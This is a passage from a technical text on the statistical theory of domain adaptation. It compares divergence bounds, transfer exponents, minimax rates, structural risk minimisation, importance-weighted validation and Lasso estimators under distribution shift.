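where A now contains the estimated divergence and its sampling margin. The theorem holds for a weight that the learner fixes in advance. To try several weights on the same labels, the learner has to apply the union bound, which adds the logarithm of their number under the root.

### The best weight

To study the effect of α, Ben-David and colleagues drop the constants and logarithms. The part of the bound that depends on α is then proportional to

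f(α) = √(d · V) + (1 − α) · A.

Moving a little weight to the source from α = 1 lowers the first term at a rate of √(d/m_T) per unit of weight and raises the second at a rate of A. If m_T is at least d/A², the second term rises at least as fast as the first falls. Since f is convex, no weight on the source can then lower the bound, even if m_S is infinite. For d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled target examples.

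Below the threshold the best weight is

α* = m_T/(m_T + m_S) · ( 1 + m_S/√( D² · (m_S + m_T) − m_S · m_T ) ), with D² = d/A².

For the same d and A, it takes these values:

| Labelled target examples | 2,500 source examples | 100,000 source examples | 1,000,000 source examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 3,132 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the target sample is below the threshold, α* is less than 1 for every positive m_S and approaches 1 gradually as the source sample shrinks. With 1,000 target and 100 source examples, for instance, it is 0.96. The formula therefore contradicts Ben-David and colleagues' description of a second phase transition, in which a learner with few target examples should also ignore the source sample if it is small enough.

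The threshold of 3,130 also depends heavily on leaving out the constants and logarithms of Theorem 3. Restoring them, with A still at 0.715 and a few thousand source examples, raises the threshold to about 340,000. Even the simplified bound allows an excess risk of 71.5 percentage points at 3,130, because √(d/m_T) equals A there by definition.

With unlimited source data, f(α) becomes α · √(d/m_T) + (1 − α) · A. This is a straight line in α, so the minimum is at one end, and the learner should use either the source alone or the target alone. For finite samples, the better of pooling and target-only training has a value of f at most twice the minimum. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, turn this into a rule. The learner estimates the divergence and λ from its labelled data. It pools the samples if the sum of the estimates is below a constant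 times √(d/m_T), and otherwise discards the source. The excess risk is then at most of order

√( d/(m_S + m_T) ) + min{ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ, √(d/m_T) }.

We can estimate λ from target labels, but only with an error of order √(d/m_T). A learner trained on those labels alone has excess risk of the same order.

### Product reviews

Blitzer and colleagues compared this bound with test errors on Amazon reviews. The task was to tell positive reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones (one or two stars). Clothing reviews were the target, and the source was reviews of one of four other product types. The researchers trained linear classifiers with a range of α values, using a convex substitute for the error count.

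They couldn't compute the bound, so they plotted f(α) with d replaced by a constant of 1,600. They set λ to zero because some classifier should do well on both product types. According to the 2010 paper, a single list of positive and negative words would probably serve for all products. They replaced A with a score from a domain classifier, which is 0 if the classifier can't tell the product types apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly with a margin. The last column gives the threshold that follows from each score.

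| Source | Distance to clothing | Target labels at which α* reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.780 | 2,630 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | 3,130 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | 8,010 |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.336 | 14,170 |

One comparison varied the product type, with 2,500 source and 1,000 target reviews. Another used DVDs and raised the number of target reviews from 250 to 2,000, with 2,500 source reviews. A third varied the number of DVD source reviews from 250 to 2,500, with 2,500 target reviews.

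In all three, the test error had roughly the same convex shape as the bound, and the α that minimised the bound gave a low error. More distant sources led to higher errors. With more target reviews, the error fell and the best α put more weight on the target data. For 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 target reviews, the formula for α* gives 0.17, 0.31, 0.53 and 0.81.

The researchers write that the plotted bounds are "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error" and claim only that the curves have a similar shape. For DVDs with 1,000 target reviews, f falls from 1.51 at α = 0 to 1.10 at α = 0.53 and rises to 1.26 at α = 1, although excess risk cannot exceed 1. The plots also omit the sampling error of the divergence. In the 2010 paper, the researchers justify this by the large number of unlabelled reviews, which they give as 5,000 to 6,000 per product type. At d = 1,601, the omitted term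 is between 9.0 and 9.7, at least nine times the highest possible error rate.

The agreement in shape is still informative, because Blitzer and colleagues used the same constant of 1,600 for all twelve curves. With a separate constant for each curve, they could have put every minimum wherever they liked. But the DVD experiment stopped at 2,500 target reviews, below the threshold of 3,130, so it shows the best weight approaching 1 but doesn't test whether unlimited source data would be useless beyond that threshold.

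### Rates that no method can beat

An upper bound may be loose, so the advice to ignore the source might result from the proof technique rather than the problem. Minimax rates can settle this for a stated class of problems. The minimax rate is the lowest worst-case excess risk that any method can achieve on the class, usually up to constants. Proving it requires showing that some method attains the rate and that every method does at least this badly on some problem in the class.

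Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, whose paper first appeared in 2019, proved the first such rates that depend on both labelled sample sizes. Instead of a divergence they use a transfer exponent. Write E_S(h) and E_T(h) for the excess risks of h on the source and the target. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if there is a constant C such that, for every h in H,

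E_T(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_S(h).

A source excess risk of ε then allows a target excess risk of at most (Cε)^(1/ρ), so a small ρ is better.

In one of their examples, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and H contains the thresholds of one orientation. The correct cut is at 0.5 in both populations. A cut at 0.6 is wrong on 5% of the source and 10% of the target, and no cut has a target error more than twice its source error. So ρ = 1 with C = 2, and the target error goes to zero as the source sample grows. Half of the HΔH-divergence is 50 percentage points, because cuts at 0 and 1 disagree on the whole target but only on half of the source. The divergence bound adds these 50 points to the source risk of every predictor, even an almost perfect one.

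The density ratio would also give a good bound here, since no weight exceeds 2. But the transfer exponent doesn't require overlap. If H contains linear rules through the origin, and the inputs lie on a sphere that is twice as large in the target, every rule has the same error in both populations, so ρ = 1 and C = 1 even though no source input occurs in the target.

The exponent is larger when source inputs are rare near the correct cut. Suppose an interval of length t next to the cut contains a share t of the target but only t² of the source. A predictor with a source error of 0.01% can then have a target error of 1%, and ρ = 2. With clean labels, 10,000 source examples help about as much as 100 target examples. In the opposite direction the exponent is 1, and no symmetric distance can capture this difference. If source inputs are concentrated near the cut, the exponent can be below 1, and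 a source example then helps more than a target example.

The minimax rate for ρ ≥ 1 is, up to logarithms,

min{ (d/m_S)^( 1/((2 − β_S) · ρ) ), (d/m_T)^( 1/(2 − β_T) ) }.

The noise parameters β_S and β_T lie between 0 and 1. At 0 they put no restriction on the labels, and the target part is the usual √(d/m_T). As β_T approaches 1 (low noise), the target part approaches d/m_T. Under the lower bound, for every learner there is a pair of populations on which the learner's excess risk exceeds a constant times this rate with probability at least 2%.

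For the worst pairs in this class, a learner loses little by discarding one of the samples, provided it discards the right one. Using a small target validation set to make this choice is unreliable. Suppose there is one possible input, 55% of its labels are positive in both populations, and the learner has already established this from unlimited source data. With 25 target labels for training and 25 for validation, both sets have a negative majority about 9% of the time, and the learner then wrongly switches to predicting negative. The method of Hanneke and Kpotufe avoids this by picking the predictor with the lowest source error among those whose target error is close enough to the lowest that the difference could be due to chance. It does not need ρ or the noise parameters as inputs.

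They also show how to spend a labelling budget. With low noise, d = 11 and a desired excess risk of 1%, the rates imply a need for about 1,100 target labels, or 110,000 source labels if ρ = 2. Buying source labels is then cheaper only if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a target label. Since ρ is unknown, their procedure buys labels from both populations in batches that double in cost, and stops when a test on one of the samples guarantees the desired excess risk. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, this costs no more than buying only whichever kind is cheaper overall from the start. The procedure assumes that the best source predictor is also the best target predictor, and it needs a large unlabelled target sample.

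If the best source predictor is not the best on the target, its excess risk on the target must be added to the source part of the rate. Like λ, this quantity can't be estimated from source labels and unlabelled inputs alone.

### When two samples are better than either

*Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024, revised October 2026) characterises when a learner can do better with both samples than by using the source or target sample alone. For example, a picture classifier might recognise an object by its shape or by the colour of the background. If both cues work equally well in the source, no amount of source data can show which to use. A few target labels can rule out the background, and the large source sample can then help refine the rule based on shape.

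Suppose there are three predictors, and h₁ is the best in both populations. Predictor h₂ is as good as h₁ on the source but 25 points worse on the target. Predictor h₃ is much worse than h₁ on the source but only 3 points worse on the target. With 1,000 target labels, uniform convergence gives a margin of error of 4.9 points for each predictor, which is enough to exclude h₂ but not h₃. A large source sample excludes h₃ but not h₂, so identifying h₁ requires both samples.

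The general result uses the predictors that remain plausible after each sample. Let ε_S and ε_T be the excess risks that the learner can achieve on the source and target populations, each using only the sample from that population. Let δ(ε_S) be the maximum of E_T(h) over predictors with E_S(h) ≤ ε_S. Existing measures, including the HΔH-divergence, bound this maximum, so the best guarantee they can give is min{ε_T, δ(ε_S)}. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead take the maximum of E_T(h) over predictors that satisfy both E_S(h) ≤ ε_S and E_T(h) ≤ ε_T (with an adjustment if there are none). Their bound is never larger than min{ε_T, δ(ε_S)}, and it is zero in the example with three predictors.

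The algorithm returns any predictor that is plausible given both the source sample and the target sample. If there is none, it minimises source error among the predictors that are plausible given the target sample. Either way, its choice is consistent with the target data, which simple pooling doesn't guarantee. If all labels are reversed in the target and the source sample is larger, pooling returns a predictor that is always wrong on the target. Fine-tuning that searches only among good source predictors fails in the same way.

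The advantage disappears for convex losses over convex classes, such as linear regression with squared loss, because the maximum over both conditions then always equals min{ε_T, δ(ε_S)}. In classification with misleading features, the maximum can be much smaller than this minimum.

### Smooth functions instead of a fixed class

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, found a different way for the samples to complement each other. The learner estimates a function f* of p features under squared loss, assuming only covariate shift and a limit on how fast f* can change, so f* need not belong to a class of finite VC dimension. If f* changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs, the standard rate is n^(−r) with r = 2/(2 + p).

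At an input x, the squared error of a suitable nearest-neighbour estimate is of order (m_S · p_S(x) + m_T · p_T(x))^(−r). Source examples therefore help most where source inputs are dense, and target examples help where source inputs are sparse. How much this matters depends on how often target inputs fall where the source density is low, which Zamolodtchikov measures by the average of p_S(x)^(−γ) over the target. The source index is the largest γ for which this average is finite, and replacing p_S with p_T gives the target index s.

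If r lies outside the range between the two indices, the rate is that of the better sample alone. If r lies strictly between them and the sample sizes are suitably balanced, the rate contains a product of powers of m_S and m_T and is faster than the rate from either sample alone.

When the inputs have a single, exponentially distributed feature and the target mean is twice the source mean, γ = ½, s = 1 and r = ⅔. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million source examples alone give an error of 0.0010, and 10,000 target examples alone give 0.0022. Together they give (m_S · m_T)^(−1/3), or 0.00046. The upper bound covers this case, but the proof of the matching lower bound uses distributions with heavier tails and covers only s below 1.

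Squared loss is convex and so is this class of smooth functions, so the faster rate might seem to contradict Hanneke and Kpotufe. But their rates summarise each sample by one number, the overall excess risk it allows, and they note that this does not capture the conditions in nonparametric work. The nearest-neighbour estimate also uses the locations of the errors. The theory has its own restrictions. It requires the probability of a small ball around x to be proportional to the density at x, up to constants, which excludes Gaussian inputs. (Links between the coefficients of the source and target models, such as differences in only a few of them, can also speed up learning, as the comparison with sparse estimators will show.)

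### Choosing among invariant predictors

Knowledge of causes can narrow the choice of predictors before the learner sees any target labels. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study linear regression where the learner is given a list of feature subsets, each of which may have the same relation to the label in both populations. In their example, the label is skin cancer and the features are two causes and two symptoms. One symptom depends on skin tone, which differs between the populations, and the other may have changed too. A predictor based on the causes alone should still work, but adding the second symptom would improve it if that symptom is unchanged.

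The learner trains one predictor per subset on the source and uses the target labels to choose. It first discards candidates that are too far from a predictor trained on the target alone. If none are left, it returns the target-trained predictor. Otherwise it repeatedly combines the remaining candidates and discards those too far from the combination. With p features and enough target examples, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

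min{ C · (p + ln(1/δ))/m_T, ε* + Δ_max + 3 · r(m_S) }.

The first part is the rate for target-only regression. In the second part, ε* is the target excess risk of the best candidate, and Δ_max is the largest gap between the best candidate and any candidate the samples are too small to rule out. The last term accounts for the error from training on a finite source sample and falls to zero as m_S grows.

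Ruling out a candidate whose risk is Δ higher than the best requires on the order of 1/Δ target examples. Picking the candidate with the lowest target error can require on the order of 1/Δ². For Δ = 0.05, these are 20 and 400 examples, ignoring constants. Kostin and colleagues also prove that on the order of 1/Δ target examples are necessary, even with unlimited source data. With fewer than a constant times 1/Δ, for every method there is some pair of populations on which its excess risk is at least Δ/8 with some fixed probability.

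This makes large shifts easier to handle than moderate ones. In a numerical version of the example, the two causes and one symptom each shift by an amount t. The source predictor that uses all four features has a target risk of ⅓ + t²/9, while the one that leaves out the shifted symptom has a risk of ½ for every t. At t = 3 the predictor without the symptom is better by 0.83, a gap that a few labels could reveal. At t = 1 the full predictor is better by only 0.056, and detecting that difference takes on the order of 18 labels.

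Simulations with 1,000 source examples followed this pattern. With four target labels and a medium shift, the procedure did worse than the best invariant predictor, and the shortfall grew with the number of candidates. With eight labels it came closer to that predictor. Both target samples are smaller than the theorem allows, since it requires m_T to be at least of order p · ln(p/δ) regardless of the gaps.

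Choosing among whole hypothesis classes can be harder still. According to *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023), source data can lower target risk considerably even then, but sometimes no procedure can match the rate available to a learner who knows the populations, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

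## Comparison with structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is the classical method for choosing among hypothesis classes when all the data come from a single population with a fixed but unknown distribution. As Vapnik describes it in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), the learner arranges its predictors in nested classes H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ … of increasing VC dimension. It minimises the empirical risk within each class and then picks the class with the lowest "guaranteed risk", which is the empirical risk plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension. For neural networks, the classes can differ in the number of hidden units or in a limit on the size of the weights. Vapnik reports that on handwritten postal digits, empirical risk minimisation alone gave a network an error rate of 5.1%, and adding a form of weight decay, which penalises large weights,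 reduced it to 4.1%.

### The oracle inequality

The guaranteed risk has to hold for whichever class the learner picks, which takes a union bound over the classes. In the version by Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, class H_k gets a share a_k of the allowed failure probability δ, and the shares add up to at most 1. A typical choice is a_k = 6/(π²k²). If d(k) is the VC dimension of H_k, Vapnik's margin becomes the penalty

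pen_k = √( (d(k) · (ln(2m_S/d(k)) + 1) + ln(4/(a_k · δ))) / m_S ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, R_S(h) is then at most R̂_S(h) + pen_k for every k and every h in H_k. Searching an unlimited number of classes adds little to the margin. For linear rules on ten features, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 9.9 points if they are the only class and 10.2 points if they are the tenth in the sequence.

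SRM returns the predictor ĥ with the lowest sum of empirical risk and penalty. Let pen(ĥ) be its penalty. For any fixed competitor h′ in H_k, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

R_S(ĥ) ≤ R̂_S(ĥ) + pen(ĥ)

≤ R̂_S(h′) + pen_k

≤ R_S(h′) + pen_k + √( ln(1/δ) / (2 · m_S) ).

The first line is the union bound, the second holds because ĥ minimises the sum, and the third applies Hoeffding's inequality to h′. Since h′ can be any fixed predictor, it can be the one with the best trade-off between source risk and penalty. The result is an oracle inequality: apart from the last term, the source risk of ĥ is at most

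min over k of ( lowest source risk in H_k + pen_k ).

The learner does almost as well as one given the right class in advance. This holds even if the union of the classes has infinite VC dimension, because the number of examples needed to compete with a hypothesis h′ can depend on h′.

Every term in this inequality concerns the source. If the target has the same inputs with every label reversed, the inequality still holds. A guarantee that the source risk is at most 5% then implies that the target risk is at least 95%. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* notes that without target data, SRM can guarantee only a low source risk.

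Minimising a bound has a drawback even on the source, since a loose bound, Sutherland warns, biases the learner towards predictors that are too simple. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, describes VC penalties as conservative and proposes penalties that depend on the training data. Under shift, a bias towards small classes also keeps the divergence down, although SRM isn't designed to do this.

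### How class size affects each term

Let ½d_k be half of the HΔH-divergence for class H_k, and λ_k its joint error. Leaving out the sampling margin of the divergence, the bound under shift is

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + pen_k + ½d_k + λ_k for every h in H_k.

SRM minimises the first two terms.

| Term | As the class grows | In SRM | What it takes to know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest source error | falls | yes | labelled source data |
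| Sampling penalty | rises | yes | VC dimension and sample size |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | rises | no | unlabelled inputs from both populations |
| Joint error λ | falls | no | target labels |

To prove the claim about the divergence, let H be contained in a larger class H′. The HΔH-divergence is a supremum over pairs of predictors, and every pair in H is also a pair in H′, so the supremum over H′ is at least as large. For λ, every predictor in H is still available in H′, so the minimum of R_S(h) + R_T(h) over H′ is at most the minimum over H. The lowest source error falls for the same reason. The VC dimension can't fall, because H′ shatters every set that H shatters. ("Rises" and "falls" include the possibility that a term stays the same.)

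The pattern is more complicated when a network consists of an encoder, which computes features, and a predictor that uses them. *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (2019) splits the bound to reflect this structure. A richer class of encoders can lower the divergence between the source and target feature distributions, but it also raises a separate complexity penalty, because different encoders may agree on the source and disagree on the target. According to *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020), this penalty is too large for very expressive encoders, while small ones fail to reduce the divergence.

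### Adding the divergence to the penalty

A shift-aware version of SRM would add ½d_k to the penalty, since unlabelled inputs provide an estimate of it. It still could not include λ_k. The following illustration uses invented numbers for three nested classes:

| | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Sampling penalty | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Half-divergence | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
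| λ | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary SRM (first two rows) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Observable criterion (first three rows) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Full bound (all four rows) | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Ordinary SRM picks the second class, which also has the lowest full bound, while the observable criterion picks the first. Adding correct information about the shift has therefore led to a class with a worse bound. This happens because the divergence term penalises larger classes, and the observable criterion omits the fall in λ for larger classes that would partly offset this penalty.

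SRM and the full bound agree by coincidence. If the half-divergence of the second class were 0.30, its full bound would be 0.56 and the first class would have the lowest bound, but SRM would still pick the second. With the original numbers, the second class has a lower full bound than the first only if its λ is more than 0.02 lower. If λ were 0.25 for all three classes, the bounds would be 0.52, 0.54 and 0.81, and the observable criterion would correctly pick the first class.

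Source labels reveal part of λ, because λ is at least the lowest source risk in the class. If we treat the source errors in the table as these lowest risks and add them a second time, the totals are 0.47, 0.39 and 0.64, and the second class has the lowest. This correction is sensible, but the totals omit the rest of λ, so they are no longer upper bounds on target risk, and the omitted part could reverse the order. Even the full bound doesn't determine which predictor is best on the target, because bounds of 52% and 41% are compatible with target errors of 10% and 30% respectively.

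### Choosing a class with some target labels

*Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* studies this choice with transfer exponents instead of the divergence. For each class, the source part of the rate depends on the exponent ρ and on the target excess risk of the best source predictor in that class. The HΔH-divergence cannot fall as classes grow, but these two quantities can rise or fall until the class contains the best source predictor overall. In one family of two-layer networks, widening the network raises ρ, but the best source predictor performs better on the target. A larger class can therefore transfer better or worse than a smaller one.

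The paper gives a procedure that achieves the rate for the smallest class containing the overall best source predictor, or the rate from target labels alone if that is better. The procedure keeps the predictors that remain plausible in all larger classes, picks one, and uses held-out target labels to compare it with a predictor trained on target data.

The proof that no procedure can always find the class with the best rate uses two nested classes with four predictors in total. Which class transfers better depends on how often target inputs fall in two small regions, and with probability at least 7/8 neither sample contains an example from either region. Suppose a learner has a million source examples and five target labels, and the exponents are 1 and 3. Ignoring constants, a learner that knows which class transfers better can reach an excess risk of 0.0001%, while the rate for the other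 class is 1%. Any learner without this knowledge has, on some pair of populations, an excess risk of at least 1/256 of that 1% with probability at least 1/8.

### Validation with importance weights

Most people choose a model by validation instead of minimising a bound. Cross-validation splits the labelled data into parts, holds out each part in turn, trains on the rest and averages the held-out errors to estimate source risk. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) warns that models with settings tuned this way can be overconfident on a shifted target.

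*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) adapts cross-validation to covariate shift by multiplying each held-out loss by the density ratio w(x). A held-out example is not used to train the predictor it tests, so the expected value of its weighted loss is that predictor's target risk. If each fold contains a single example, the expected cross-validation score is exactly the expected target risk of a predictor trained on m_S − 1 examples. The proof does not restrict the loss, the model or the training method, but it requires w to be known and finite.

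In one simulation, the learner fitted a straight line to a curve. Source inputs were normal with mean 1 and standard deviation ½, and target inputs were normal with mean 2 and standard deviation ¼. The learner used 150 source examples to choose how strongly to weight the training losses. Over 1,000 runs, the average target error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.069 with the best choice in each run. In a simulated classification task, the error rates were 13.2%, 10.8% and 9.0%, in the same order. The gain was smaller on 14 real data sets in which a program had to recognise intended movements from brain signals. Weighted cross-validation had a lower error than ordinary cross-validation on three and the same error on eleven.

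Unbiased scores can still lead to a poor choice of model, as Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge, because their variance may be high. Suppose we use the 10,000 source messages from the density-ratio example to compare 100 filters trained on other data. A union bound over the filters increases the margin in Bernstein's inequality from 10.0 to 17.9 points.

The scores can also be skewed. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) simulates normal inputs with a standard deviation of 0.75 in the source and 1 in the target. The second moment of the weights is only 1.59, but in small samples the estimate is too low for most data sets and much too high for a few. With two validation examples, underestimates are about twice as common as overestimates, and they lead to the wrong amount of regularisation. With 32 examples the skew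 has nearly disappeared, although Kouw and Loog expect problems with more features to need more data.

Zhang and colleagues argue against estimating the weights first, citing Vapnik's principle that, when information is limited, one should avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step.

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes the weights from a network's learned features, on which the populations are usually more alike, to try to reduce the variance. It also uses a control variate. The true weights average 1 over the source, so if they average 1.2 in the validation sample, it has too many heavily weighted examples, and the method corrects the score to compensate. If the average weight and the weighted error have a correlation of 0.8, the best such correction removes 64% of the variance.

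Kaichao You and colleagues describe their validation score as an unbiased estimate of target risk. This requires the covariate shift assumption to hold for the features as well as the inputs. The assumption fails for the features in the matching example from Zhao and colleagues, where a rule that makes no errors on the source would get a perfect validation score but misclassify every target example.

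### When the simplest model is the right one

So far, a complexity penalty has served only to control sampling error. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* that it can also select a predictor that works on the target, without any target data. In their motivating experiment, they trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on pictures of circles that varied in background (light or dark), colour (blue or red) and size (large or small). The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations, and the model also produced accurate pictures of the other four.

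They then trained a small network to copy three numbers from input to output, again with four of eight combinations as the source. The network also copied correctly on the target. Networks trained to copy on the source but do something else on the target had larger sums of squared weights. This supports the idea that the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the source, but only for a task whose intended rule is very simple.

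The theory assumes covariate shift and a model with parameters β that can represent the true distribution of labels given inputs. Several values of β may minimise the expected source loss, because source data leave predictions elsewhere undetermined. The central assumption is that the true value β* is the simplest of these minimisers under a complexity measure K(β) fixed in advance, such as the sum of squared parameters. The learner minimises

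empirical source loss + μ · K(β),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. K has to be convex, smooth and non-negative, with K(0) = 0. The loss must have bounded third derivatives, and any local minimum that is not global must be worse by a fixed amount. The empirical loss must also stay within B · √(ln m_S/m_S) of its expected value for all β at once, for some constant B.

In the constant-gap regime, every other source minimiser is more complex than β* by at least Δ > 0, and the expected source loss curves upwards in every direction around each minimiser. Ge and colleagues set μ = (8B/Δ) · √(ln m_S/m_S). The penalty on a wrong minimiser is then at least 8B · √(ln m_S/m_S) larger than the penalty on β*, while chance can favour it by at most a quarter of that. For large enough samples, the excess target risk is, with high probability, at most a constant times

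(ln m_S/m_S) · ( Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) + (B²/Δ²) · ‖I_T^(1/2) · I_S⁻¹ · ∇K(β*)‖² ).

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, as in the bound for doubly robust adaptation. The first term is the risk added by estimating β* from source inputs. The second arises because the penalty pulls the estimate away from β* by an amount proportional to μ, which increases the risk by the square of that amount. Halving the gap Δ therefore quadruples the second term. Apart from the logarithm, the rate is 1/m_S, but the learner needs to know B and Δ to set μ.

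The vanishing-gap regime is meant for minimisers that form a continuous curve or surface, so some are almost as simple as β*. The theorem requires any minimiser whose complexity exceeds that of β* by a small amount Δ to lie within a distance Δ^τ of β*, with τ at least 9. The rate is then 1/m_S^(1 − 2/(3τ)), up to a logarithmic factor, or about m_S^(−0.93) for τ = 9.

This condition can't hold on such a curve. Because K is smooth, moving a small distance r along the curve changes the complexity by at most a constant times r. The condition would then require r to be at most a constant times r⁹, which is false for small r. In an example from Ge and colleagues, labels equal (β · x)², the first feature is always 0 in the source, and its true coefficient is 0. If K is the sum of squares, changing this coefficient to t adds t² to the complexity and moves β by t, so τ is only ½. The penalty still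 correctly sets the coefficient to 0, since the source loss doesn't depend on it, but the theorem doesn't explain this result.

The more basic objection is to the assumption that the truth is the simplest option. Let labels be sin(βx) plus noise, with β between −6 and 6. Source inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and target inputs are 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. The values β = 1 and β = 1 − 2π ≈ −5.28 give identical predictions on every source input and opposite predictions on every target input. With K(β) = β², their complexities are 1 and 27.9, so the penalty makes the learner choose β = 1. If the true value is −5.28, the learner gets the sign wrong on every target input, and more source data makes this error more certain. The data have the same distribution under both values of β, as they do for the two targets that differ only in λ.

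The answer can also depend on how we write down the features. Suppose a label equals a shape feature, and in the source a colour feature always has the same value. Minimising the sum of squared coefficients gives each feature half of the weight, so the prediction is wrong whenever the two differ in the target. If we record colour in units that make its values three times as large, colour accounts for 90% of the prediction. (Sparsity, another form of simplicity, doesn't depend on units, but it can't choose between shape and colour either, and it gives no warning about a pixel that changes only in the target.)

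In SRM, a poor choice of complexity measure only increases the number of examples the learner needs. In a version that Sutherland describes, the penalty depends on the length of the shortest program for each predictor in some language fixed in advance. For a program of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 19 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 1.9 with a million, so with enough data the learner can do nearly as well as a good predictor even if that predictor's program is long. When several predictors fit the source equally well but differ on the target, however, the choice between them depends on the complexity measure at every sample size.

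## Comparison with sparse estimators

Sparse estimators prefer predictors that use few features. A clinic might record 1,000 measurements per patient, of which only ten help to predict an outcome, and a method that finds those ten has much less to estimate. The best-known sparse method is the Lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It fits a linear predictor β · x, with one coefficient per feature, by minimising

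(1/m_S) · Σ_i (y_i − β · x_i)² + 2μ · ‖β‖₁,

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a coefficient away from zero costs 2μ per unit right from the start, so the Lasso leaves it at exactly zero unless the feature reduces the squared error faster than that. (A penalty on squared coefficients costs almost nothing near zero, so it shrinks coefficients without removing them.)

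Suppose labels equal β* · x plus noise, and only s of the p entries of β* are nonzero. If μ is chosen suitably and the source features are not too strongly correlated, the Lasso's excess source risk is of order s · log(p)/m_S. Bellec, Dalalyan and colleagues (2016) note in *On the prediction loss of the lasso in the partially labeled setting* that no estimator has a better rate. For s = 10 and p = 1,000, the factor s · ln(p) is about 69, while the corresponding factor for ordinary least squares is p = 1,000.

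The constants are large here too. Bellec and colleagues give an explicit bound on the excess risk of a variant of the Lasso that also uses unlabelled inputs from the same population. With uncorrelated features coded as −1 or 1, labels between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.7 for 10,000 labelled examples, which is larger than the excess risk of always predicting 0 (at most 1). With a million labelled examples, the bound is 0.017.

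### From coefficients to target risk

If the relation is truly linear and covariate shift holds, β* is the same in both populations. Let v = β̂ − β* be the error in the estimated coefficients. The noise averages zero at every input, so it cancels in the comparison with β*, and

R_T(β̂) − R_T(β*) = E_T[(v · x)²] = vᵀ Σ_T v,

where Σ_T = E_T[x xᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the target inputs. This is at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ_T times the squared length of v. The Lasso's squared coefficient error is also of order s · log p/m_S under a condition on the source correlations, so a learner that recovers the coefficients from source data has a low excess risk on every target whose inputs aren't too large.

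This argument uses neither a density ratio nor overlap. For a hundred independent features, each with variance 1 on the source and 1.5 on the target, the second moment of the importance weights was about 1.8 million, but the quadratic form is only 1.5 times as large on the target as on the source.

The assumption of a linear relation replaces the earlier assumption of overlap, because it determines the labels at inputs the source never contains. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) describes it as a common assumption for high-dimensional regression, because models with very many parameters are expressive enough to contain the true relation. The assumption can fail badly for simpler models. For example, the best straight-line fit to y = x² on source inputs between 0 and 1 has a mean squared error of 0.006 on those inputs, but 1.34 on target inputs between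 1 and 2.

### Features that are identical in the source

Recovering the coefficients may also be impossible. Suppose the label is x₁, and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁ in the source but is independent of it in the target. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both populations. The predictor (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂ makes no source errors for any t. For t between 0 and 1, its ℓ₁ penalty is also constant, so the Lasso objective is the same for every t in that range.

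On the target, the excess risk is 2t². It is 0 if the learner uses only x₁, 0.5 if it divides the weight equally, and 2 if it uses only x₂. Always predicting 0 would have an excess risk of 1. The example satisfies both covariate shift and the linear relation, and more source data doesn't help. In the bound of Bellec and colleagues, the failure appears as a compatibility constant of zero in the denominator. This constant measures how much a change in the coefficients must change the predictions, and it is zero here because changing the coefficients by (1, −1) doesn't affect source predictions.

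Near-copies cause a milder version of the problem. If the correlation between the two features is 0.99 in the source and 0 in the target, an error in the direction (1, −1) adds 100 times as much to the risk on the target as on the source. Unlabelled inputs are enough to detect this danger, because the features move together in the source and separately in the target, but they aren't enough to determine which of the two features determines the label.

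### The square-root Lasso and its ball

A variant called the square-root Lasso minimises

√( mean squared error on the sample ) + μ · ‖β‖₁.

The practical advantage of the square-root lasso is that a good penalty weight μ doesn't depend on the noise level, which is usually unknown. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that it is also exactly the predictor with the lowest worst-case squared loss over a ball of distributions around the sample. An adversary may move the features of the training examples, but not their labels, as long as the average squared distance moved is at most μ². The distance for one example is the largest change in any single feature.

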